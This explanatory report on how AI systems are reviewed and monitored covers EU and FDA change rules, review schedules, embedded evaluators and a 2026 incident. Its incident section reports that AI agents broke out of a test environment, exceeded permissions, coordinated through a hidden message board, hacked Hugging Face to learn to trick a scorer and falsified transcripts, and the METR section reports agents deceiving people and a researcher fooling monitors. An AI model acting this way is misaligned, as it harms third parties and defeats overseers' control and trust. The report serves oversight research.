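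Schnurr wants the Commission's guidelines to include criteria, worked examples and a list of the layers where changes occur: the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards and the organisation's arrangements for human oversight. He wrote for the think tank CERRE, whose members include Apple and Microsoft. Such companies have an interest in predictable rules with few reassessments, but his examples show real ambiguities. The EU has time to settle them because it has postponed the high-risk duties to late 2027 or 2028.

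The EU's Joint Research Centre has described two ways to determine whether a modified general-purpose model has become a new one. Testers can compare the two versions' abilities or individual answers directly, or use proxies from the modification process to estimate how much the model has changed.

### Changes approved in advance for medical AI

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) uses a more detailed form of advance approval, called a predetermined change control plan. Manufacturers normally need a new FDA review before significantly changing a medical device. Congress authorised the plans in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on their use for AI software two years later. For example, a company that sells software for finding fractures in X-rays could seek advance approval to retrain it on images from new scanners.

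1. The company describes each planned modification. It specifies what will change, and whether every hospital will get the same version.
2. It writes a modification protocol, which covers how it will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and release the update. The protocol sets the pass mark for the tests in advance.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each modification, the effect of the modifications on one another and their cumulative effect.
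4. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device. If it authorises both, the plan becomes part of the authorisation.
5. When the company later retrains the software, it follows the protocol. If the new version passes, the company records the results and releases it without another submission.
6. If the version fails, the company cannot release it under the plan. A significant change outside the plan needs a new submission, and so, in general, does a change to the plan itself.

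Reviewers do their work earlier, judging the tests and pass marks before the company has a finished update it is eager to sell. But the company runs the tests and decides whether a change falls within the plan, so the FDA relies on honest records and on its ability to inspect them.

The method suits a device with a narrow purpose and a measurable standard of success. The maker of a fracture detector can state in advance how many fractures a new version must find. A developer training a more capable general-purpose model can't list the model's new abilities beforehand, but it could set targets for narrower changes, such as requiring a new filter to block a stated share of dangerous requests. As in the hospital example, an update can pass every test in its own plan and still disrupt another company's software, unless the impact assessment covers the systems that use the updated system's output.

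### The Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) sets separate rules for developers of the most capable general-purpose models. Signing the Code is voluntary and offers a way to show compliance with duties in the AI Act that the Commission could begin enforcing in August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

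Before placing a model on the market, a signatory sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The report must explain why the model's systemic risks (large-scale dangers such as help with biological attacks or loss of human control) are acceptable, and list the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. These are validity conditions under another name, and the developer writes them down before it has a reason to dispute them.

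A signatory must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The Code gives five examples:

- One of the listed conditions has come about.
- The model's capabilities, tendencies or means of acting have changed materially or will do so, for instance through further training, more tools or more computing power per answer.
- People's use of the model, or its integration into other systems, has changed materially or will do so.
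- A serious incident or near miss has involved the model or a similar one.
- New developments suggest that the earlier assessment is materially inaccurate, for example by casting doubt on whether the tests reflect real use.

In the fourth example, one company's model breaks into an outside network, and other companies with similar models may have to reconsider their own justifications. The last example covers a review that goes out of date because its tests have lost their value.

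On these grounds, the developer must carry out a full risk assessment and update its report, though it need not repeat parts that are still appropriate. It has a "reasonable amount of time" after learning of the grounds to finish. If it is deliberately changing the model, it must finish both before making the change available. It must send the AI Office the updated report within five business days of approving it internally. A developer acting in good faith can take up to 15 business days if it first sends an interim report with its justification.

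Each developer must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, unless a model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed, the developer will release a more capable model within a month, or the model qualifies as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Between full assessments, the developer runs lighter tests at trigger points it chooses, based on time, computing power, user access or other measures. It also reassesses its whole safety framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework no longer works.

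External evaluators take part in the full assessment alongside the developer's own testers. They must have relevant expertise and secure procedures, and must not depend on the developer financially or managerially. The Code requires that they get adequate access, information and time, and describes 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

A developer may do without external evaluators in two cases. One is when it searched early, for example through a public call open for 20 business days, but failed to appoint anyone qualified. It must then explain the failure in its report and account for the added uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. This exception could matter in practice because few qualified evaluators are available, and the developer itself conducts the search.

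The other exception applies when the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, a reference model for the risk in question. The developer must not foresee any materially different way for the model to cause harm, or know of any difference between the models that would materially raise the risk. The model must also score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. An outsider can learn little from equal scores on a saturated benchmark, so this exception is only as reliable as the tests. The Code requires state-of-the-art benchmarks for this reason.

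The reference model must have completed the full assessment, unless it was on the market before July 2025. This prevents a developer from comparing each new model with the last exempt one and gradually moving away from anything outsiders have examined.

The developer normally decides whether a change meets the conditions for reopening a review. The AI Office can question that decision, but it may not learn of a change the developer considers immaterial until the next report.

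### A prompt edit, a new tool and ten small updates

A system prompt can be a few lines long, and developers may edit it within hours, as OpenAI did to restrain GPT-4o's flattery. Requiring a full review for every such edit would be unreasonable. Under the Code, the Model Report contains the system prompt, so the AI Office can see which version the developer described. An edit requires an update only if it materially undermines the safety justification. An instruction to stop refusing questions about viruses probably would, but an instruction to use shorter sentences would not. Because even a short edit can undermine the justification, the developer needs to run some tests to find out whether an update is required.

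Such rules also assume that the developer knows what has changed. By xAI's account, an employee bypassed code review to modify Grok, and the people responsible for deciding whether a change should reopen a review may have learned of it from the chatbot's public answers.

Giving a model new tools is easier to classify. The Code and the UK institute's list both name it as an example, and Schnurr says that tools that let a high-risk system act more autonomously can affect its compliance. It is harder to decide when the change begins, because developers often try a new version on a small share of users first. Schnurr notes that the AI Act exempts testing before release but not "testing in real-world conditions", and that only high-risk systems have a regulated route for such tests. If a trial on 1% of a chatbot's users counts as research, many people may encounter the new tool before anybody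 reopens the review.

Small updates can also add up to a large rise in risk without triggering a review. Suppose a 10% rise in some measure of risk triggers a review, and a developer makes ten updates that each raise the measure by 3%. If the developer compares each version only with the one before, no comparison reaches 10%, even though the total rise is about 34% (1.03^10 ≈ 1.34).

If it instead compares each version with the last one that reviewers examined, the rise is 9.3% after three updates and 12.6% after four, so the fourth update triggers a review. That version becomes the new baseline, and the eighth update triggers another review. The last two updates leave a rise of 6.1% that reviewers have not examined. With the same threshold and updates, changing the baseline results in two reviews instead of none.

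| Rule | Prompt edit | New tool | Ten updates of 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Reassess if unforeseen and it affects compliance or purpose | Same rule, and more likely to apply | Fixed baseline, but the definition concerns a single change |
| Code of Practice | Update if it materially undermines the justification | Named example, if the change is material | Compare with the existing justification, with a six-month backstop for top models |
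| Anthropic's October 2024 policy | Covered by the six-month limit | Covered by the six-month limit | Compare with the last fully assessed model, at a fourfold threshold |
| UK institute's list | Only if the update is significant | Named example | Only if the model passes the state of the art or one update is significant |

*How four sets of rules treat the three cases.*

The AI Act uses the initial assessment as the baseline, which should prevent gradual drift. But it defines a substantial modification as "a change", so a provider that made ten updates might argue that none of them affected compliance individually. The Commission could prevent this by stating in its guidelines that providers must assess the combined effect of successive changes.

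### The Boeing 737 MAX

A trigger works only if the right reviewers learn of the change. Boeing's 737 MAX had flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal tail. In the version that Boeing first assessed for safety, MCAS acted only in unusual high-speed manoeuvres and could move the tail by at most 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to about 2.5 degrees. The software could activate repeatedly based on a single sensor's reading.

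Boeing's extension of the software to new flight conditions did not formally require a new safety assessment. A spokesman for the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), told the New York Times in 2019 that this was because the change did not affect what the agency considered the most critical phase of flight, at higher cruising speeds. The rule did not cover the conditions Boeing had just added.

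Some of the people who needed to know about the change were also not told. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found in 2020 that the FAA's flight-test staff knew of it, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training requirements told the inspector general that they did not. In a 2021 agreement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA's training group about MCAS. A jury acquitted one of them of fraud the following year. The FAA approved training requirements without knowing how far the software could act, and pilots' manuals did not explain MCAS.

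In October 2018 and March 2019, faulty sensor readings activated MCAS on two flights. Both crashed, killing 346 people. The crashes had several causes, including MCAS's reliance on one sensor, and a fuller notification might not have prevented them. But it would have given the training officials a reason to reopen their decision.

AI developers now have similar control over what reviewers learn. Reviewers would depend less on developers if they automatically received notice of every change to the model, prompt, tools and filters, including changes the developer considers minor. Each notice should go to whoever is responsible for the conclusions the change might affect, because at the FAA some staff knew of a change while others kept relying on the old description.

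### When triggers fire too often

More sensitive triggers lead to more reviews. In the example of ten updates, lowering the threshold from 10% to 5% raises the number of reviews from two to five, because every second update triggers one. But it also reduces the largest rise that can build up without a review from 9.3% to 3%. Whether that is worth three more reviews depends on how dangerous the risk is and how long a review takes.

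Triggers can also go off by chance. If a developer runs 20 independent tests on each version, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly indicating a material rise, at least one will do so for 64% of versions (1 − 0.95^20). Reviewers who see mostly false alarms may start to treat real ones as routine. Developers can repeat a test that gives a surprising result before starting a full review, which avoids many false alarms with little extra work.

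Frequent reviews take time from people who are hard to replace. Critics of fixed deadlines argue that they divert safety engineers into writing redundant documents, and Anthropic lengthened its interval on the grounds that rushed tests find less. Triggering reviews too often can also fill the queue and delay each result, which can undo much of the benefit of the trigger.

A strict trigger can even delay safety improvements. Schnurr notes that the AI Act's definition also covers changes for the better, so a better filter could in principle require the same reassessment as a worse one. If OpenAI had needed to finish a full review before restoring the earlier GPT-4o, users would have had the sycophantic version for longer. A developer could be allowed to release an emergency fix at once and have it reviewed afterward, provided it reports the fix immediately and cannot use the exception for ordinary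 updates.

Reviewers can also limit how much work they do when a change reopens a review. Schnurr cites the EU's general guide to product rules, under which manufacturers need not repeat tests on aspects that a modification does not affect. The AI Security Institute piloted three tiers of testing. The first uses automated tests to cover many dangers at low confidence, and takes one to two weeks including quality checks and reporting. Worrying or surprising results lead to the second tier, which is one to two weeks of testing with more manual work. Large jumps in capability lead to the third, which is several weeks of work by specialists.

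Suppose a system has 12 possible material changes a year and an in-depth review takes four weeks. Reviewing every change in depth would take 48 weeks, almost a full year for one team. If every change first gets a one-week automated check and only a quarter go on to an in-depth review, the total falls to 24 weeks. This is safe only if the automated check rarely misses a dangerous change. The institute said it is an open scientific question how far results in one tier can stand in for those in a higher one.

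## When reviews take place: before release, at intervals or continuously

Reviewers can examine a system before its release, at fixed intervals, after a particular event, or continuously. Outside testing before release was the first of these to become common. *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026), from Apollo Research, a group that tests models for deception, says such testing is now largely standard practice, though two years earlier it was unclear whether it would catch on. The release date gives reviewers a deadline, and until then the developer can still change or delay the product.

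| When reviewers look | What they can detect | What they miss | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Dangerous abilities and weak safeguards in the version they test | Harm during training or internal use, and later changes | A delayed release, or too little time for testers |
| At fixed intervals | Gradual changes in models, rules and staffing, and risks across several models | Problems that begin and end between reviews | Repeated demands on staff and confidential records |
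| After an event | How and why a particular failure happened | Failures nobody notices, and evidence nobody kept | Urgent access when the company is busiest |
| Continuously | Misbehaviour and changed settings as they occur | Activity outside the monitored systems, and warnings that staff misread | Permanent access, computing power and people to answer alerts |

*Four review schedules compared.*

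Testing before release delays the developer's revenue, so there is pressure to keep the testing short. A periodic review does not delay the release, but the developer also loses less by ignoring it. Continuous monitoring finds problems soonest, if someone with the authority to act reads the alerts.

### How long outside testers have had

METR received an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4.5 about a week before its release in February 2025. It had early versions of o3 and o4-mini, released that April, for about three weeks. The Financial Times reported the same month that some of OpenAI's testers were getting only days to test models. One person who had tested GPT-4 told the newspaper that some of its dangerous abilities became apparent only two months into testing. In 2026 SecureBio had four business days with Astra, while AEF-1 and the EU's Code of Practice both use 20 as a guide.

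These cases are too few to establish a trend, and the groups were testing for different things. Access also affects how much testers can do in a given time. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside groups testing GPT-5 received early checkpoints, some of OpenAI's own results and versions with fewer safeguards. Several could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning text it writes before answering. This text can reveal that a model is deliberately underperforming.

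Outsiders can sometimes save time by reviewing the developer's experiments rather than running their own. OpenAI ran experiments to find out how dangerous gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and retrain, could become if a criminal retrained it. Few organisations outside the big companies could afford to run those experiments, so outside reviewers spent several weeks examining OpenAI's methods and results, and OpenAI changed its procedure in response. Such a review can find errors in the developer's reasoning, but it relies on the developer's data.

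Giving evaluators more time would not solve the problem of cost. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reports that rapid development and sharply rising computing costs are putting pressure on evaluators just as models' abilities become harder to measure.

### Harm before release

Even a long test of the final version comes too late for some dangers. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) observes that testing before release is standard for products that mainly endanger the consumer, such as cars and children's toys. An unsold car is unlikely to hurt anyone, but a developer may give an unreleased model access to its code, passwords and computers, and thieves can steal a model before its release. Models also act in software environments during training, so one that finds a way out can reach other people's systems before its developer has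 finished it.

A company's procedures can matter as much as its models. Two developers who run the same test on the same model face very different risks if only one stops the test when an alarm goes off. Brundage and colleagues warn against "abstraction errors", in which a reviewer examines one component and treats the result as a judgment of the whole. They want the auditing field as a whole to cover digital systems, computing hardware and governance practices, even if a single audit concentrates on one.

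### The Hugging Face incident of July 2026

In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities, the models broke out of their test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were running as agents, which are copies that use software tools to work through a task. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model. The others were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a public model that METR had tested before its release.

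OpenAI (2026) said it had never intended to release the research model, so a review that began only when a developer prepared a public release would never have covered it. OpenAI had also turned off the safeguards it uses on its public products to measure the models' full abilities. It later concluded that those safeguards would have identified the activity as unsafe, but the test ran without them, so a favourable review of the safeguards would not have applied to it.

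The technical report that OpenAI published in August gives this sequence of events:

- On 13 May, agents in training runs began finding notes that other agents had left on a shared internal service, and the notes grew into an improvised message board.
- Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and noticed forbidden internet access.
- On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking evaluation, but on-call staff advised that it did not need to stop.
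- On 5 July, responders found that agents had taken administrator-level control of the shared service, and took it offline. OpenAI blocked the weaknesses it had found and resumed the hacking tests two days later.
- From 11 to 13 July, agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems.
- On 16 July, Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.
- On 19 July, OpenAI detected suspicious activity inside its own network. The next day it connected this to Hugging Face and began containing it, and on 21 July it told the public.

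OpenAI's monitoring had produced a warning two weeks before the break-in, and its staff had seen related behaviour a month before that. Even in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the message board. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the company acknowledged that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. More testing of the models might not have corrected this, but a reviewer of the company's procedures could have asked who had the power to stop a test and whether one team's reports would reach the others.

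Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the agents' behaviour. Wijk and colleagues found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack. The agents' reasoning showed that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task.

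OpenAI initially said that the models broke in to obtain test solutions. After investigating, Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and some already had the answer but expected the scorer to reject it because of how they had obtained it. Developers who tried to prevent a repeat only by hiding the answers better would leave this motive in place.

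The investigators published their findings on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended. They had about 1,300 transcripts, each too long to read in full, so they relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. The investigators used roughly $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI in six days.

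The investigators had less access than METR had recommended for such investigations. According to The Decoder, METR's recommendations included running every model involved, interviewing staff and searching the training data for similar behaviour. At OpenAI the investigators could interview researchers but could not run the main model, which the company had shut down. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could redact non-public information. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its response or how the behaviour had arisen in training. The public therefore has only OpenAI's account of why staff allowed the evaluation to continue in June.

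Incident reporting rules, like release testing, can miss internal models. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the internal model that did most of the work in the breach.

### Training-run assessments

Reviewers who had examined OpenAI's training runs in May and June could have found the message board before the July tests. They might also have found one of its causes. Axios reports that OpenAI's training sometimes rewarded agents for getting results by unintended methods, which can make them more likely to use such methods again.

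Apollo Research proposes that outsiders routinely assess training runs. Its main concern is scheming, in which a model secretly pursues goals its developer did not intend. Apollo argues that a scheming model can escape detection in its final version only if it is careful enough to avoid visibly bad behaviour while its developers can oversee it, and if they cannot understand its reasoning well enough to predict what it would do in other situations.

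A model might meet both conditions at the end of training without having met them throughout. Suppose that halfway through a run, a model writes that it will follow its instructions only while someone is checking. If the developer then trains it to produce more acceptable reasoning, the final version may never write this, whether or not its goals have changed. A reviewer with access to the halfway checkpoint would have evidence that the final version doesn't provide.

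Apollo divides the work into three kinds of assessment, which reveal different things and need different access.

1. In a checkpoint evaluation, reviewers test versions saved during training. The developer can run a fixed set of tests for them and return the full results, including the models' reasoning. Apollo prefers that reviewers query the checkpoints directly, because they can then follow up on a surprising answer.
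2. In a data inspection, reviewers examine what the model learned from: its example answers, practice environments and reward signals, and records of its attempts. These can show whether the model behaved badly in training itself, and whether it earned rewards for doing so. They may also help distinguish one faulty dataset from a pressure that runs through hundreds of environments, which is harder to remove.
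3. In a process review, the developer keeps a log of what went wrong during training and how it responded each time. Reviewers look for repeated changes that may have removed the visible signs of a problem without removing the problem.

Each repair in the third kind may be reasonable on its own, but a developer that keeps adjusting training until alarming reasoning disappears is in effect selecting for a model whose reasoning looks harmless. Apollo acknowledges that nobody yet knows how much of this is acceptable.

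Training data and methods are among a developer's most valuable secrets, so Apollo proposes starting with small pilots. For instance, if a model's behaviour changes sharply between two neighbouring checkpoints, the developer could share only the data it used between them. Alternatively, the developer and reviewers could practise on an old training run. Reviewers would work on computers the developer controls, with limits on how much data can leave. These limits would protect large datasets, but not a training technique that a reviewer could describe in a sentence. Developers would have to rely on confidentiality agreements to protect such techniques.

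These assessments can run alongside training, so Apollo doesn't expect them to delay releases. Whether they would work is less certain. Nobody has found a scheming model outside experiments, so there is no proven test for one, and a model might hide its goals at every stage of training. Apollo also intends to carry out such assessments itself, so it would benefit if they became standard. Still, the incident at OpenAI involved visible misconduct in training rather than well-hidden scheming, and even simple checks might have caught it.

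### Matching the schedule to the speed of change

Brundage and colleagues propose different kinds of review for things that change at different speeds. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture in depth at intervals, since these usually change slowly. A new release or a serious incident would start a separate review. Automated checks would continuously monitor what changes fastest, such as the system's settings and how it responds to the software that customers connect to it.

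These checks would in effect turn a finding into a live certification that lapses automatically when a key validity condition fails. Suppose auditors certify that a chatbot is safe for public use as long as a certain model version runs behind a certain filter. An automated check reads both settings every hour. If an engineer turns off the filter at noon, the certification lapses by one o'clock, even if nobody has yet decided whether the change is dangerous. With an ordinary report, customers would keep relying on the old conclusion until somebody withdrew it.

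This addresses the delay in noticing a change but not the time a new review takes, so a fast-changing system can still lack a current conclusion for much of the year. Automated checks also work only for conditions a computer can observe. A computer can check that test agents cannot reach the internet, a condition that had failed at OpenAI by 26 May. It cannot check whether on-call staff would stop a dangerous test, so auditors would have to interview people, read past decisions and perhaps run drills.

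Someone also has to check that the readings are genuine, because a developer that supplies its own could report an old setting by mistake or on purpose. Brundage and colleagues present continuous monitoring as part of a mature auditing system, but write that their two highest levels of assurance are not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the highest level.

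### Dynamic safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In industries such as rail and nuclear power, engineers usually write one before a system begins operating and revise it by hand. In 2024 Carmen Cârlan and colleagues proposed a dynamic version for frontier AI, in which software helps people keep the argument up to date. They adapted methods used for self-driving cars and demonstrated them on a safety case about hacking.

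1. The developer states its main claim, for example that releasing a model will not significantly help criminals break into computers.
2. It breaks this into smaller claims: the model rarely completes difficult attacks, the filter blocks most dangerous requests, and staff quickly close accounts that get around the filter.
3. It attaches evidence to each claim, along with an indicator and a limit. The filter, for instance, must block at least 98% of dangerous requests in a weekly test.
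4. Software collects new readings and compares them with the limits. If the filter's score falls to 94%, the software marks that claim, and every claim that depends on it, as no longer supported.
5. People investigate. They may repair the filter, restrict access or find new evidence, and then revise the argument.

A live certification shows that a conclusion has lapsed, whereas a dynamic safety case also shows which part of the reasoning has failed. In this example, reviewers would have to recheck the filter and the main claim but could keep their findings about how quickly staff close accounts.

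The method depends on the initial argument being correct, as Cârlan and colleagues stress. If nobody considered that agents might cooperate, no indicator will measure cooperation, and the case may appear sound even while agents are cooperating. An outside reviewer could look for claims the developer left out and ask who set the limits, since a developer that can lower its own limit from 98% to 90% can keep the argument intact on paper.

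### METR's Frontier Risk Report

On 19 May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, which covered February and March 2026 and reviewed companies rather than a single new product. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), they gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, including how their staff used AI agents.

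METR asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It divided the question into what the agents could do, whether they would attempt something harmful, and whether safeguards would stop them.

METR measured the agents' abilities with six benchmarks and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own infrastructure. When progress was easy to check, the agents could complete some software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were much weaker at strategic judgment and stealth.

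METR assessed AI agents' motives by collecting incidents from public reports, the companies' private disclosures and its own tests. It put little weight on artificial demonstrations of misbehaviour. Agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded their permissions to finish the task or appear to. But outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no egregious attempts by agents to gain long-term power.

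Company monitoring caught many cases of harmful behaviour, but its quality varied. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving agent and could disable or fool the monitors with modest effort. The monitors could not see the researcher's private notes, and METR judged that with access to them, the monitors would have caught the researcher almost immediately. At the time, the most advanced models needed to reason in text to do hard tasks, so a monitor that read this text would have had a similar advantage.

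METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but that they could not hide a large one from an active company investigation or keep it going if the company made shutting it down a high priority. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible in the coming months.

The report appeared seven weeks after the period it covered. By then OpenAI's agents had been using their message board in training for six days. In July they attacked Hugging Face without permission, and OpenAI took days to discover the attack. OpenAI had started those agents itself, so the incident does not fit METR's definition exactly, but it supports the warning that the risk was growing. It also shows a weakness of periodic review, because the next report could only describe the incident after it happened.

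METR considers regular company-wide assessments much more promising for assessing misalignment than reviews of one model at its public release. The findings on internal agents support this, since a product test would have missed much of the evidence. It is unclear from one report whether four competing companies would keep granting the access these assessments require.

### Continuity of knowledge

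Nuclear inspectors have long had to check what happened between their visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses the term continuity of knowledge for an unbroken record of where nuclear material and equipment are and whether anyone has tampered with them. Inspectors measure a container of uranium, seal it and point a camera at it. If the seal is intact and the recording is complete when they return, they can normally rely on the earlier measurement.

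In February 2021 Iran restricted the monitoring it had accepted under the 2015 nuclear deal. Some cameras kept running, but Iran withheld the recordings, and in June 2022 it removed cameras. The IAEA later reported that it had lost continuity of knowledge about Iran's production and stock of centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and could not restore it. Inspectors could still count the centrifuges at sites they visited, and new cameras could record activity from then on, but neither could show how many centrifuges Iran had built during the gap in monitoring and put elsewhere.

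The IAEA also lost track of Iran's enriched uranium after Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025 and inspectors had to withdraw. Inspectors who regained access could in principle find the uranium and measure it again, but there was no complete stock of centrifuges to return to.

Whether a gap in AI oversight can be filled later depends on what the developer saved. If reviewers miss a test but the developer has saved the model, they can run the test later on an exact copy. But if the developer did not record what a model did during training, reviewers can't learn from a copy of the final version whom it contacted or what it changed. After the Hugging Face incident, investigators could recover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the main message board because OpenAI still had the records. Even so, Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified small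 parts of about 7% of the transcripts, apparently as experiments. More extensive tampering might have left a permanent gap.

The comparison with nuclear inspection also fails because someone can copy a model's files without removing anything. Inspectors can detect missing uranium by comparing what enters a plant with what leaves, but copying a model creates no shortage, and reviewers cannot use a seal on one copy to track the others. They would need to watch the places where copies could run or leave, such as computing clusters and network connections.

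Inspectors also have a narrower question to answer, mainly whether a state has diverted material or hidden equipment, and a complete record can largely answer it. Even with a complete record of an AI model's actions, reviewers would still have to judge how it would behave with new tools or in situations it has not yet encountered.

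## Evaluators working inside AI companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside reviewer who works inside an AI developer with continuing access to its systems, records or staff. Reviewers who tested only OpenAI's public products would have had little chance of preventing the Hugging Face attack, because they could not query the internal research model and nobody would have told them that staff had let a hacking test continue after an alert. An embedded evaluator might have found out about both the model and the decision to continue the test. In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each agreed to accept embedded evaluators, on very different terms.

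### What each kind of access can establish

A developer might claim that it would quickly notice and stop an AI agent that tried to break into another company's computers. How much of that claim a reviewer can check depends on what the developer lets the reviewer see.

With public access, a reviewer can test whether the released product refuses hacking tasks. But that tests the product with its filters on, and the claim is about agents inside the company. The developer's own publications help a little, but Brundage and colleagues point out that public information rarely gives the exact conditions of a test or shows whether the company softened or withheld bad results.

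Deeper access to a model can let a reviewer query unreleased versions, switch off filters, read the chain of thought or examine the calculations inside it. The reviewer can then study whether the agents would attempt a break-in and whether their reasoning would reveal the attempt. But the reviewer can't learn from testing the model who receives an alert at night or what that person does next.

Company records can show what the agents did and how people responded. At OpenAI, they could have shown the alert of 27 June and the advice not to stop the test. Records can also reveal weak support for a published claim. METR reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 argument about automated research and concluded that one of Anthropic's sources, a survey of model use, provided little evidence about the overall risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size and the coarseness and framing of its questions.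 Its own earlier research had also shown that well-calibrated answers to such surveys are hard to get.

Interviews with employees help reviewers understand the records and learn of others they did not know to ask for. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said employees "help you find your blind spots" (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Employees can also be wrong, or afraid to speak, so reviewers need to check what they hear.

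Good reviews combine several kinds of evidence. For its review of Anthropic's 2025 pilot sabotage report, METR used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. It also tried to indicate which conclusions depended on non-public evidence. Documents that existed before the review are especially useful because nobody wrote them to satisfy the reviewer.

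### The four AI Assurance Levels

Readers of an audit usually can't see the evidence, so they need to know how much of it the auditors checked themselves. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show this.

1. At Level 1, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about one system. A reader can conclude that the system had the stated properties, provided that the company's information was accurate.
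2. At Level 2, auditors see more non-public information, depend less on the company's statements and take a wider view of risks across the company. A reader can have some confidence in claims about how the company works as well as in claims about a model.
3. At Level 3, auditors would take even less for granted and examine the company's systems, processes and risks more fully. A reader could place more confidence in a judgment of the whole company but could not exclude a determined deception.
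4. At Level 4, auditors could rule out any deception serious enough to matter. A reader would no longer have to assume that the company had been honest with them.

Brundage and colleagues recommend Level 1, which they considered the peak of practice in January 2026, as the baseline for frontier AI. They want the leading developers to reach Level 2 soon. The levels describe the strength of the evidence, so an audit at any level can reach a favourable or damning conclusion.

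Placing an evaluator inside the company does not by itself raise the level. If the company chooses which files and people the evaluator sees, the evaluator still depends on the company. Brundage and colleagues also found that developers usually grant non-public access through individually negotiated contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Readers who don't know those terms cannot judge how much to trust a clean report.

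### A three-week pilot at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research tried such an arrangement before either company announced a programme. From 21 July to 11 August 2026, each sent one researcher to OpenAI to look for weaknesses in the system that monitors its AI agents. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers could see internal code and documentation and speak to some technical staff. They had escorts on site and worked on OpenAI's devices, which stayed on the premises.

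Two people working for three weeks found several new weaknesses, some of which could have let agents avoid monitoring or security restrictions. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had since fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards. METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes when they published their summary on 22 October.

OpenAI was also expanding the system during the review, while the evaluators assessed it as it existed on and before 21 July. The public therefore read about a version at least 93 days old, which OpenAI had since expanded and, by its own account, repaired. The summary is good evidence that OpenAI's monitoring had gaps in July, but weak evidence about the monitoring in October, because repairs can fail and new parts can bring new weaknesses. Someone would have to repeat the tests to find out whether the monitoring still had gaps.

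OpenAI received a 61-page report, but METR and Redwood agreed to publish only a broad summary, from which OpenAI could redact sensitive information. Unlike in some earlier evaluations, the evaluators had no independent right to disclose the redactions, though they said they expected more transparency in future. There is good reason to withhold details of a weakness that attackers could use, but disclosing that a redaction existed, and whether it affected the evaluators' conclusions, would not have helped an attacker.

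### The September pledges and the evaluators' conditions

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to bringing in outside evaluators, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to do the same, promising them "employee-like access". Later that month, both companies signed the White House accord, which includes a more general pledge on outside evaluation.

"Employee-like" can mean many things, since a new engineer and a head of safety see different parts of a company. On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, which brings together evaluation organisations, published an open letter with a more exact demand. In AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than 100 signatories set out five conditions:

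- Evaluators are independent of the company and keep full editorial control. They have no other significant business with it and accept no payment that depends on their findings.
- Each company takes in several organisations with different expertise, and lets them explain where they disagree with one another or with its staff.
- Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms. They can speak to the company's board directly. The company may redact only to protect certain interests, such as security, privacy and intellectual property, and only within a time limit.
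- The company cannot retaliate, for example through lawsuits, when evaluators reach unflattering conclusions, and their funding does not depend on pleasing it.
- Evaluators have the same access as senior employees who carry out comparable risk assessments, except to sensitive data about customers and other third parties. They can talk to relevant staff candidly and one to one.

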